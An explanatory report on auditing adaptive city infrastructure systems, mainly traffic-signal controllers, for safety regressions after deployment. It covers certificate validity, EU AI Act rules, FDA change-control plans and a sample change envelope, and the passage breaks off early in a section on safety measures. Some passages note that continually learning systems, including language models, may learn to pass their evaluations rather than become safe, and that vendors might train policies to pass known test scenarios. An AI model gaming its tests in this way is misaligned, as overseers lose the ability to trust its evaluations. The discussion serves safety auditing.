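# Auditing adaptive AI in city infrastructure for safety regressions after deployment

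## How adaptive city systems work and how they change after launch

Adaptive systems are control systems whose outputs change with live conditions. Cities use them to set the length of green lights, the speed of water pumps, the temperature of district heating and the voltage on local power lines. Some are learning systems, whose parameters or rules change after deployment, continuously or in batches. A city approves such a system largely on evidence from before launch. Auditing it for safety regressions means checking, months or years later, whether the system now in service is still as safe as the one the city approved.

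The vendor is the company that builds and updates the system (the "provider" in EU law). The operator is the city department or utility that runs it (the "deployer"), and the auditor is independent of both. A safety regression is a change that makes the system less safe, on a stated measure, than the approved version. The measure must be stated because a single change can reduce rear-end collisions but increase injuries to pedestrians. The term comes from programming, where a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work, and is unrelated to regression in statistics.

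### The control loop

Traffic signals are the clearest example of how adaptive city systems work. *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Kitali, 2025) divides the process into four steps: detect, analyse, optimise and implement. Detection usually relies on cameras or on inductive loops, which are coils of wire under the asphalt that register the metal of a vehicle above them. Pedestrians press a button, or a camera detects them, as in the trial at Manly in Sydney described in the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer*. A roadside cabinet collects the readings and, in the setup Kitali describes, sends them to a controller in the cloud.

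The software then turns the readings into an estimate of demand. SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), one of the oldest adaptive systems, uses the "degree of saturation", roughly the share of a lane's capacity that traffic used during the last green. If a 30-second green could have let 15 cars through and 12 went, the lane was 80 per cent saturated. The estimate leaves out anything the detectors miss, so if a loop doesn't register a cyclist, the software sets the signal timings as though the cyclist weren't there.

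The software uses the estimate to choose signal timings, which in a coordinated network are mostly the cycle length, the split and the offset. The cycle length is the time one full round of greens takes. The split is how that time is divided among the phases, each of which is a set of movements that have green together. The offset is the delay between the start of green at one intersection and the start at the next, and it lets a group of cars meet successive green lights. SCATS adjusts all three in real time at more than 450 intersections in Doha. *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations* (Nader Nezhad and Mohammed, 2026) reports that the network handles about 24 million vehicle movements a day.

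Finally, the signal controller, a computer in the roadside cabinet, switches the lamps. Between phases it inserts a yellow interval and usually an all-red interval, which gives the junction time to clear. Traffic reacts, the detectors measure the reaction, and the loop begins again. This feedback is important when a system learns from its own data. For example, if the timings keep pedestrians waiting so long that many give up or step out without pressing the button, the detectors register fewer requests, the estimate of pedestrian demand falls, and the next round of learning is less likely to shorten the wait.

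Other networks follow the same loop at different speeds. A water utility measures pressures and tank levels, forecasts the day's demand, and sets its pumps and valves to meet it, often pumping when electricity is cheap. Pressure is one of its safety parameters, which are measurable quantities with a limit that the system must respect. It must stay above a minimum because dirty groundwater can enter a leaking pipe if the pressure inside drops too far.

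District heating carries hot water from a central plant to many buildings. The software measures outdoor and return temperatures, forecasts heat demand, and sets the supply temperature and pump speed. These changes may take hours to reach the far end of the network. Lower temperatures save fuel, but *Legionella* bacteria can multiply in a building's hot-water tank if the water stays lukewarm.

On a local electricity network, the software estimates voltages and power flows from a limited number of meters, then adjusts transformers, batteries and switches. Separate protective relays disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous, regardless of the software's commands.

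### Four sources of change

An adaptive system may behave differently in October than it did in March because its inputs, parameters, code or surroundings have changed. An auditor watching from the street may be able to see much of this or very little.

An adaptive system's outputs usually change because its inputs change. A football match or a closed lane alters the traffic, and fixed rules turn the new traffic into new signal timings. SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique), the British counterpart of SCATS, works this way. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (Traffic Advisory Leaflet, 1999) describes it as responding automatically to traffic fluctuations, without the pre-prepared signal plans that cities must otherwise keep up to date. Anyone can record the timings with a video camera, but to tell whether the rules have changed, an auditor also needs to know what the detectors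 reported at the time.

Changes in relearned parameters are much harder to see. SCATS has fixed rules, but it also relearns a "maximum flow" for each lane with a suitable detector. *Use of SCATS MF to Calibrate SIDRA Saturation Flow* (Nash, Akçelik and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system measures the flow in every signal cycle, takes the highest value of the day provided it falls within a reasonable range, and smooths the result over five days. The lane in the example above, with room for 15 cars in 30 seconds, has a maximum flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. If the stored figure slips to 1,500, the same 12 cars amount to 96 per cent saturation instead of 80, on this simplified arithmetic, and the software may give that lane more green at the expense of the others, although nobody has released an update or edited a rule. The stored values also need careful interpretation. In three regions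 of Melbourne, Nash and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the detectors concerned carried a flag, because staff had locked the value by hand, the system had substituted an estimate, or an alarm had marked the value as unreliable.

Newer controllers can relearn far more than one number. In reinforcement learning (RL), software tries out signal choices, receives a numerical reward for results such as shorter queues, and adjusts its policy, the function that assigns a signal choice to each traffic situation. A revised policy can change every decision at every junction at once. An auditor observing from outside would see only indirect evidence of the revision, in the form of different signal timings for traffic that looks the same.

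Vendor updates change the code itself, and the vendor's documents can reveal more about these changes than observation on the street. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists the faults that a 2016 maintenance release corrected. In the old code, one of the optimisers could violate the minimum or maximum length of a stage (the British word for a phase), and a stage could also exceed its maximum after the system had given priority to a bus. Another entry describes a compiler that mishandled an expression in the release build, the version meant for customers, so its test results differed from those of the debug build, which programmers use to find faults. Testing only the debug build would not have shown an auditor how the customers' version behaved.

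Updates can also change what kind of system a city has. In September 2025, the vendor TRL launched SCOOT 8 AI, which adds prediction to a product line that had worked without it for decades (Norman, 2025, *TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system*). Updates are also getting easier to deliver. Miovision (2026), a Canadian vendor, announced a platform that generates new timing plans with a genetic algorithm (a search method that repeatedly combines and selects candidate plans) and sends them to junctions remotely once an engineer has approved them. Operators also make changes themselves. In Doha, engineers rewrote the night-time phase sequences of more than a hundred junctions using the ordinary configuration tools of SCATS, with no new hardware or vendor release. Separate legal rules determine whether a certificate remains valid after any of these changes.

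The remaining source of change is the city itself. When a school opens, a bypass diverts lorries, or electric bicycles become common, unchanged software then runs in conditions nobody tested it for. The auditor can observe these changes from outside, through traffic counts and planning records, but there will be no new version number to prompt a check. Miovision puts the usual interval between retimings of ordinary signals at three to five years, which is long enough for a timing plan to become outdated.

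Learned policies may suffer more from such changes than simple rules do. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five existing RL controllers on an artificial grid of 16 intersections, then ran them without further training on simulated traffic from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. In one of the Jinan data sets, fixed timings gave an average travel time of 453 seconds, and "max pressure", a simple rule that favours the movements with the greatest build-up of vehicles, gave 274. The five RL controllers ranged from 347 to 663, and three of them did worse than the fixed timings. When Zou and colleagues trained the controllers on each test set, RL outperformed the traditional methods. These results are simulated travel times from a team with a rival product, and a city seldom changes as abruptly as a move from an artificial grid to Jinan. Still, they are a reason not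 to assume that a frozen policy will keep performing as well as it did at launch.

### What cities run in 2026

Many traffic signals do not adapt. The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic* reports that 433 of the city's 578 signalised intersections run on fixed timings, 71 adapt using loops in the road and 74 adapt using cameras. Established adaptive products mostly optimise under fixed rules. One of them, SCOOT, was already in use in more than 170 towns and cities in 1999. Another is Pittsburgh's Surtrac, which Mirjalili (2026) presents as an example of AI at the signals in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*. Surtrac keeps recomputing a schedule for the vehicles approaching each junction, but its method of computation stays the same.

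An auditor therefore learns little from the label "AI". In San Anselmo, California, a controller has run one busy intersection since August 2025. According to USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), it simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowable plans. This is optimisation, and the account mentions no learning. In Beijing's Haidian district, a system in service at 19 intersections generates about 200 candidate plans in 50 seconds and extends the green light for congested traffic by 1 to 15 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). That account also leaves open whether any part of the system relearns.

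Two Queensland trials have yet to start. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) announces a trial at one intersection later in the year, using equipment from the Austrian firm SWARCO that, according to WhichCar, already operates in Denmark. Brisbane plans a six-month pilot at 37 intersections from early 2027. The new software will connect to the city's existing SCATS, according to Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers*, so an auditor there would have to examine two adaptive layers, one on top of the other.

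Reinforcement learning (RL) has been used on real streets in a few places. Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2022, in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, that nobody had yet deployed an RL signal controller in the field. This seems to conflict with an undated account by the British vendor VivaCity, published in Highways News as *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. It describes a comparison trial in which an RL controller ran one Manchester junction from 7am to 7pm without staff watching. The controller adapts automatically to changes in demand, but the account does not make clear whether its policy changes too or only its outputs.

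The best-documented case is Traffic-R1, a small language model developed by Zou and colleagues that controls ten intersections in an unnamed Chinese city and serves more than 55,000 drivers a day. An auditor should read the description of its training closely, because the "online" stage took place entirely in a simulator. In a six-week trial, the average queue fell from 34.5 under manual control to 31.3. The headline results cover queues and staff hours but include no safety measure. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the trial kept them from analysing in detail how the model's errors might destabilise traffic at scale.

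None of these accounts documents a controller that keeps training on live traffic while it runs the signals. Vendors publish little about their training, so this is weak evidence that the practice is absent, but the research literature supports the same conclusion. Zou and colleagues call field use of RL rare, and much of the current work stays in simulation, like the Toronto study that USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving from simulation to real streets, cites a review that lists imperfect detection, safety requirements and the cost of online exploration among the main obstacles. An RL controller improves by exploring, which means trying choices whose results it cannot yet predict, and at a real junction those trials would put the people crossing at risk.

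### The independent protective layer

Cities keep a layer of protection between the timing software and the lamps that does not depend on the software being right. The signal controller provides part of it by enforcing minimum times for green, yellow, all-red and the pedestrian crossing. If the software requests a change of phase too early, the controller delays it until the minimum has run out. The other part is a conflict monitor, a separate device with its own electronics, which a learned timing policy cannot alter. It reads the voltages on the lamp circuits and compares them with a table of permitted combinations. If two conflicting movements have green together, the monitor takes the junction out of normal operation, in North America usually by switching it to flashing lights.

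Researchers have built similar protection into learning controllers. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) describes a signal logic unit that surrounds the learned policy and enforces the regulatory and safety requirements. Müller and Sabatelli restrict the policy to phases without conflicting greens and mask every transition the rules do not permit. Both designs are sound in principle, but a software mask gives an auditor less assurance than a hardware monitor, because the vendor may be able to change the mask in the same release that updates the policy.

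The layer prevents a few immediate dangers, chiefly green lights for crossing streams of traffic at the same moment and a pedestrian signal that ends before people can get across. It does not prevent harms that arise from a legal sequence of lights. An enforced crossing time fixes how long the pedestrian green lasts once it appears, but not how long people wait for it. A policy rewarded for moving vehicles can keep postponing that green, and some of those waiting will cross on red. If a camera fails to detect a person at the kerb, the green may not appear at all. A queue can also spill back from one junction through the next and trap an ambulance while every monitor along the road measures correct voltages. The SCOOT faults of 2016 included stages that ended too soon and stages that overran their maximum. A controller with its own minimum times would have caught the first kind but not the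 second, because an overrun creates no conflict and only makes everyone else wait longer.

Risky signal phases are the best-documented gap in hardware checks. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed combined SCATS logs, crash and violation records and video from Doha. They found that one permitted phase, which gives opposing through traffic green together, had a disproportionate share of red-light entries and conflicts at night and in other quiet hours. A conflict monitor allows this phase because the two streams do not cross. The engineers set up rules for 133 junctions, of which 98 now skip the phase when demand is low and 19 permanently drop one or more risky phases. They also lengthened the all-red interval on critical approaches by three to four seconds. Red-light entries fell by about 18 per cent at the treated junctions and barely changed at the comparison sites. Severe near misses fell by more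 than a quarter, and average delay rose by 3 to 5 per cent. The people who designed the change also evaluated it, using short video samples, and left its effect on pedestrians and cyclists to later work. But lights that passed every hardware check still differed in how dangerous they were, and that finding does not depend on the evaluation.

The protective settings can also change. Doha lengthened its all-red intervals at night, whereas Moreton Bay plans to shorten the transition between conflicting movements to save drivers time, "while maintaining safe margins". Each choice may suit the local streets. An auditor who finds the protective layer intact therefore still has to check which values it enforces and whether the city approved them.

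### An illustrative network

A hypothetical city, with made-up figures, helps illustrate the problems of auditing. Its traffic signal network has 40 intersections, each running a 90-second cycle. The controller relearns its policy from operating data once a week. Cameras detect pedestrians, and separate hardware enforces crossing times and prevents conflicting green lights. The network has about 160 recorded crashes a year.

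Most of this system resembles equipment that cities already own or are testing. The weekly relearning goes beyond documented practice, but perhaps not far, since vendors already generate timing plans automatically and install them remotely. With relearning, the system has all four sources of change: the timings vary with traffic, the policy relearns, the vendor can update the controller or the camera software, and the city itself keeps changing.

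At 90 seconds a cycle, each intersection completes 960 cycles a day and the whole network completes 38,400. The network averages four crashes per intersection per year, far fewer than the 33 or so that Kitali reports for large Florida intersections before adaptive control. Each weekly version of the policy therefore runs for almost 270,000 signal cycles, during which about three crashes occur across the network.

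## When a certificate for a learning system stops being valid

An assessor who certifies an adaptive system states that a particular version met particular requirements under particular conditions, and cites the evidence. For the illustrative network, the statement might cover version 1 of the timing policy at 40 named intersections, with traffic and pedestrian numbers close to those of the launch year. The requirement might be that every registered pedestrian gets a green light within 90 seconds. The evidence might be a simulation and a four-week shadow run, in which the software receives live inputs but its outputs control nothing.

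*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through physical machinery, ties each safety claim to one system configuration, range of tasks, environment and body of evidence. After a material change, nobody can presume that the old evidence still holds. A certificate can lapse even if the system is as safe as before, or safer, but the city has no grounds for relying on the system until someone checks it.

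### What each kind of change breaks

Ordinary changes in traffic do not invalidate the certificate if they stay within the range the assessor considered. For example, if the assessment included match days, the certificate covers unusual signal timings after a football match.

A certificate applies to one version of a learning system, so it stops being valid when the system relearns. In the illustrative network, version 1 runs for seven days, and a year later the policy has gone through 52 revisions. The simulation and the shadow run tested version 1, so their results are no longer valid evidence for the policy in use. SCATS has fixed rules, but the same thing happens on a small scale when it relearns the maximum flow of a lane.

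Like relearning, a vendor update replaces the version, but it can change more of the system. If a release changes the software mask that blocks forbidden transitions, the system may no longer enforce the requirements it was certified against. An update can also reveal that earlier evidence was never sound. Correcting SCOOT's compiler fault, for example, did this for any tests run only on the debug build.

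Changes in the city break the conditions of a certificate without changing the software version, so they are easy to miss. For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 developers, assessors and researchers about systems that change after assessment. They cite the grocery service Instacart, whose software for suggesting replacement products fell from 93 to 61 per cent accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. They therefore argue against fixed validity periods, such as those of European data protection certificates, which can last up to three years if the system does not change substantially. They want assessors to base each system's period on how fast its surroundings change. The interviews date from 2022 and record professional opinion rather than measurements, but the argument also applies to traffic signals.

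### Research on assessments that expire

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that safety evaluations depend on the model staying fixed. Developers train a model, freeze it, have it evaluated and then deploy it, so the results apply to the model people use. If the model keeps learning from its users, it soon differs from the one the evaluators tested, and their report no longer describes it. The post gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from users who object when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to relax its limits.

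If a model that keeps learning is also tested continuously, the tests become part of the experience it learns from, and it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. In a signal network, this could happen if test traffic ended up in the next week's training data.

The Oxford argument concerns language models, and according to the post, the most advanced of these will probably not learn continually at scale for some time. The argument applies only partly to the illustrative network, which learns in weekly batches, so an assessor has a fixed version to examine for seven days at a time. In a language model, the same parameters hold the safety training and everything else, so new learning can overwrite the safety training. The post proposes separating stable safety components from those that learn. Traffic signals already have this separation in their independent protective layer,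 within the limits of what that layer enforces.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how audit results change over time for language models that companies rent from providers and access over the internet. Each model received a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university to indicate gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with models from five providers and 248,400 requests in total.

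Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, so the direction of this bias persisted. By the following September, however, the providers had retired two of the four models in the first audit, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed. The advantage of an elite education had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine effects found a change that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005), but none of the nine was significant on its own under the study's stricter test, which allows for the small number of founder names. A repeat five weeks later detected no further change in this model, although another provider's model shifted clearly over the same period.

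The replacements differed from their predecessors in all four pairs. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's old model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. With its successor, this gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

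Facchini also read the providers' documents. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. In the two cases where the study could compare promised and actual notice, both providers gave three months instead of six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. When Google began sending requests for one model to its successor, it announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's replies showed it.

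The study covers only one task and measures bias rather than physical safety. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so Facchini cannot tell whether the provider adjusted the surviving model or replaced it. Three of the four comparisons between old and new models also span a year, so they cannot separate the effect of replacement from the effect of time. The percentages do not apply to traffic signals, but a city whose timing software runs in the vendor's cloud is in a similar position, because it also knows the software only by name. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and auditing again whenever the model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and a city can write both requirements into its contract.

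### The EU rule on substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a certified high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer (European Commission, *Article 43*). Whether a signal network counts as high-risk is a separate legal question.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains the Act's definition of a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose a vendor adds a function that gives delivery vans priority at traffic lights. If the original assessment did not cover this function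 and it lengthens pedestrian waits enough to affect compliance, the vendor needs a new assessment.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Under the recital, changes to their algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. Article 43(4) also requires the technical documentation to describe them. An auditor should therefore ask for the passage that describes the change and the evidence that someone assessed it.

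CERRE points out that the exception covers only changes within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks. Weekly relearning in the illustrative network could qualify if the original assessment examined the learning process and its possible results. It would probably not qualify if the vendor had submitted version 1 and merely mentioned that the policy would "improve over time".

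Vendor updates can also escape reassessment because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. For example, CERRE considers a vendor's recalibration of a hospital system under a plan declared in advance unlikely to be a substantial modification.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including its operator, legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A city in the EU that rewrote the phase sequences of a high-risk system, as Doha's engineers did with their own system, could be responsible for a new conformity assessment. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original vendor, so the vendor's records may not show the change.

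None of this binds cities yet, because EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### What the exception leaves open

The largest gap is that it is unclear how specific a "pre-determined" change has to be. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A vendor who describes future learning in general terms can later claim that almost anything was foreseen, while a narrower description will require more reassessments. Until the guidelines appear, an auditor can ask whether someone who had read only the original documentation could tell if this week's policy fits the description. If they could not, the vendor determined little in advance.

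It is unclear whether routine retraining invalidates a certificate, even when the new data are of the same kind as the old. CERRE gives the example of a recruitment system that an employer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups. Retraining a traffic policy on last month's traffic could likewise move a few seconds of waiting from drivers to pedestrians, shifting the risk to different people even though the vendor's procedure has not changed.

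Changing a system's settings raises a similar difficulty. The employer in CERRE's example can also adjust scoring weights through the vendor's interface, which may alter the risk without changing the code or the training data. In a signal network, the weight given to pedestrian delay could be such a setting.

Systems that depend on each other are even harder to certify. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds. A permitted update to the scoring system can push the other two outside the range of inputs on which their vendors validated them, even though nobody has changed them. Cities have the same arrangement where one company's cameras feed another company's signal-timing software. If an update makes the cameras produce fewer false detections but miss more people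 in dark clothing, the timing software receives fewer pedestrian requests and gives more time to cars. Each vendor can still truthfully report that its own product is within its approval.

Small changes can also add up to a large one. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also warns against reading the rule so broadly that companies stop improving their systems, and recommends that the rule normally exclude routine changes. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, though CERRE states that the views are the author's alone. The unclear cases the paper identifies do not depend on its recommendation about routine changes.

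For now, auditors can borrow a test from the draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which CERRE recommends as a model. The test is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Auditors can apply it to a camera update or a changed setting as easily as to a new policy, provided they examine the whole chain from detector to lamp.

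### Three ways to keep a certificate valid

A city can freeze the system and have each new version assessed before release. The certificate then always matches the version in use, and responsibility for each release is clear. However, assessment slows updates. If each one took six weeks, for example, the network could adopt at most eight new versions a year instead of 52. The experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that a round of learning often requires reassessing the entire system, and that this expense is a main reason organisations avoid continuous learning. The city can also change while the system is frozen, so the certificate still needs conditions on traffic and street use.

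Alternatively, the city can approve a change envelope, which is a range of changes that the vendor describes and an assessor examines in advance. The system may then alter itself within that range without a new assessment, as long as each weekly version passes an agreed test. Most of the work comes at the start. However, the assessor has to judge policies that do not exist yet. The system will keep leaving an envelope that is too narrow, while approving one that is too wide means accepting policies whose effects nobody has examined.

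The city can also keep the certificate conditional on continuing evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates with an expiry date and any operating conditions, which the authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. Approval would require a minimum score on each of five dimensions, so that good results on one could not compensate for bad results on another. The proposal comes from a single author, and its formula needs correcting because it defines one of the five scores as expected harm but requires every score to be high enough, so a system could be rejected for having low expected harm. Conditional approval does not depend on that formula, and ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a procedure for continuous auditing.

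Of these approaches, only continuing evidence can reveal a change in the city as well as a change in the software, but the evidence arrives after the public has been exposed to the change. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that monitoring tools likewise detect deviations only after they occur. With about three crashes a week across the illustrative network, crash records alone could not show in time that a new policy was more dangerous. The city would also have to pay for monitoring for as long as the system is in service.

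A change envelope whose approval lapses when the evidence turns bad is probably the most practical option for a network that relearns every week. Freezing suits systems that change a few times a year, including most adaptive signals that cities run in 2026.

### The medical-device precedent

The most developed form of change envelope comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024, and the current edition is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer files the plan with its application to market the device, so the FDA can authorise the device and its future modifications together. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer then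 does not need a new marketing application for each authorised modification.

According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a plan should describe the planned modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. A manufacturer may skip further authorisation for a change only if the plan specifies that change and the manufacturer carries it out as the plan prescribes, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*. A permitted change therefore falls outside the plan if the manufacturer skips a validation test that the plan requires.

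Cities can copy this structure, but few have anyone to fill the FDA's role for signal software. The FDA examines the plan before the device reaches patients, and the manufacturer cannot approve its own plan. Unless a city's contract names an independent assessor, the vendor may end up both defining the envelope and deciding what falls inside it.

A manufacturer can test a new version of an image-reading program on stored scans with known diagnoses, because the program's answer doesn't alter the scan. A city learns less from testing a new timing policy on recorded traffic, because the policy would have changed the queues, the waiting times and perhaps people's willingness to wait. The city therefore needs a simulator, and the envelope can't be more trustworthy than the simulator's model of how people behave.

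Local conditions also matter more for traffic signals than for medical devices. One plan can cover many copies of the same device, but 40 intersections have different layouts, crossing lengths and users, so a change that is harmless at one may be dangerous at another. A doctor can also read a device's updated labelling and disregard its output, while a pedestrian has no such information and no other signal to use.

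Weekly relearning is also more open-ended than the specific, planned modifications that the FDA expects, such as retraining a program to accept images from a new scanner. The signal vendor knows the learning method but can't predict what the policy will learn, so the envelope has to rely more on limits and tests than on descriptions of the change.

### A sample change envelope

The table gives an envelope for the example network. All its figures are illustrative, and a real city would have to justify each one.

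| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| What may change | Once a week, the policy's weights, which determine how each intersection divides its 90-second cycle |
| What stays fixed | The cycle length, permitted phases, minimum greens, crossing times, all-red times, reward function and camera software |
| Bounds on behaviour | Every registered pedestrian request receives a green within 90 seconds. The average green of any phase moves by at most 3 seconds a week, and stays within 6 seconds of the approved baseline |
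| Training data | The network's own detector and signal records from the past eight weeks, plus separate pedestrian counts. The vendor leaves out test traffic and days with camera faults or road closures |
| Test before release | The new version runs through 500 fixed simulated scenarios, then a 48-hour shadow run. It must meet every bound and do no worse than the approved baseline on each safety measure. If it fails, the previous version stays in service |
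| Events that end the approval | Any change to a fixed item, a change in road layout, pedestrian numbers at any crossing more than 25 per cent above the assessed level for four weeks, a week with missing logs, a confirmed safety regression, a serious injury to which the timings contributed, or the passing of twelve months |

The city compares later versions with the approved baseline, a fixed version whose safety performance has been measured. The envelope needs both limits on green times because a weekly limit alone would let a phase move by 30 seconds in ten weeks. The separate pedestrian counts guard against the feedback loop in which long waits lower the recorded demand. Leaving out test traffic addresses the Oxford concern about systems that learn from their own evaluation.

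The test scenarios should include conditions that are rare in an ordinary week, such as a failed camera, an ambulance stuck in a queue or several hundred people leaving a stadium. The auditor should keep some scenarios secret from the vendor. Otherwise, the vendor may train the policy to pass the known scenarios without making it safer in others.

The events in the last row cover changes that the weekly test cannot catch. A camera update ends the approval even if the timing policy stays the same, because it would change the policy's inputs. A rise in pedestrian numbers ends it because the assessor never examined the policy in those conditions. The twelve-month limit is a backstop for gradual changes that trigger none of the other events, and it doesn't guarantee that the certificate is safe to rely on for the full year.

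When the approval ends, relearning stops. The city must then decide whether the last approved version can stay in service while an assessor examines the change. If the problem lies in that version or in the new conditions, the network should switch to its fallback plan, the fixed mode it uses without the adaptive system.

### Why bounds on parameters are not enough

A simpler envelope would limit the parameters themselves, for example by allowing no weight in the policy to change by more than 5 per cent. The Oxford post includes a similar idea, that deployed models should stay within a measurable distance of their evaluated state. A computer can check the limit on weights in seconds, but the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour has changed.

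A simplified policy might decide once per cycle whether to include the pedestrian green. It multiplies the number of people waiting by a weight and includes the green if the result exceeds the number of queuing cars. With a weight of 12.1, one person waiting while 12 cars queue gets a green in that cycle. If relearning lowers the weight to 11.9, a change of less than 2 per cent, the policy skips the green and keeps skipping it as long as 12 cars are queuing at each decision and nobody else arrives to cross. The longest wait, previously under 90 seconds, now has no fixed limit, although the weight stayed well within its bound.

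A bound on parameters can allow a dangerous change and reject a harmless one. Real policies have thousands of weights, and small changes to them can add up. If a score is the weighted sum of 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, raising every weight by 0.001 raises the score by 1, which may be enough to reverse a decision. By contrast, doubling every weight in a policy that picks the highest-scoring phase doubles every score, so its choices stay the same.

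For this reason, the sample envelope limits waiting times and green times and requires each version to be tested on scenarios. Where possible, the city should enforce a limit outside the learned policy, for example with a fixed rule that turns the pedestrian signal green before 90 seconds have passed. If the rule works, the limit holds for every registered request, whatever the policy learns.

Even bounds on behaviour cover only what is measured. The 90-second limit applies to registered requests, so it does not protect a person the camera misses. Facchini's DeepSeek result is a measured example of the same problem, since the bias shrank in the amounts but grew in the decisions. Limits on individual intersections can also miss effects between them. Forty sets of timings may each stay within their bounds and together send a queue back through the next junction, so the tests need to simulate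 the whole network.

### Would reassessment block safety updates?

Vendors can object that frequent reassessment makes cities less safe because it delays repairs. If each city had needed a six-month assessment before installing the 2016 SCOOT release, stages could have kept overrunning their maximum length for six more months. The definition of substantial modification does not clearly exempt repairs, since it refers to changes that "affect" compliance, and an improvement might count. Brecker and colleagues report that organisations already avoid retraining because they fear unwanted changes. They add that static systems often reach the market where learning ones cannot, although a static system can also become unsafe as its surroundings change.

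Reassessment need not repeat every test. The European Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which CERRE cites, does not require new tests for aspects that a modification leaves unchanged. It also allows software updates to count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A correction to one line of SCOOT's stage-length code could count as maintenance, with a short test to confirm that nothing else had changed.

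This works less well for a relearned policy. A new set of weights can alter every decision at every intersection, so an assessor can rarely say which aspects are unaffected. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees were describing this difficulty when they said the whole system often needs reassessment. Cities can reduce the cost of reassessment by automating the test. In the sample envelope, each weekly version is tested on the same scenarios, and an assessor steps in only if it fails or an event ends the approval. The envelope can also allow urgent repairs. The vendor could install a correction at once if it restores behaviour the assessor had approved. It would keep the previous version ready and complete the full test within two weeks (again an illustrative figure).

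The label "safety update" should not be enough to let a change go ahead before testing. As the gap in Doha's evaluation illustrates, an update can protect drivers but lengthen the wait at a crossing, and the city would not know without a test. Changes that create new behaviour are therefore worth some delay, while repairs that restore approved behaviour can go ahead before they are tested. The remaining burden is heaviest for small cities, which may be better off with a system that does not relearn at all.

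## Choosing the safety limits and the baseline

The sample change envelope requires each new version to do no worse than the approved baseline on every safety measure. To apply that rule, the city must first list the measures, set a limit for each, and choose the baseline. If it waits until there is a dispute to make these choices, the vendor and its critics can each pick the figures that suit them.

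### Three tiers of safety measures

A city can sort its measures into three tiers by how it should respond to them. The first tier contains rules that the system must never break. The second contains surrogate safety measures, which are frequent events, such as near misses, that give evidence about rare accidents. The third contains outcomes, meaning crashes and the injuries they cause.

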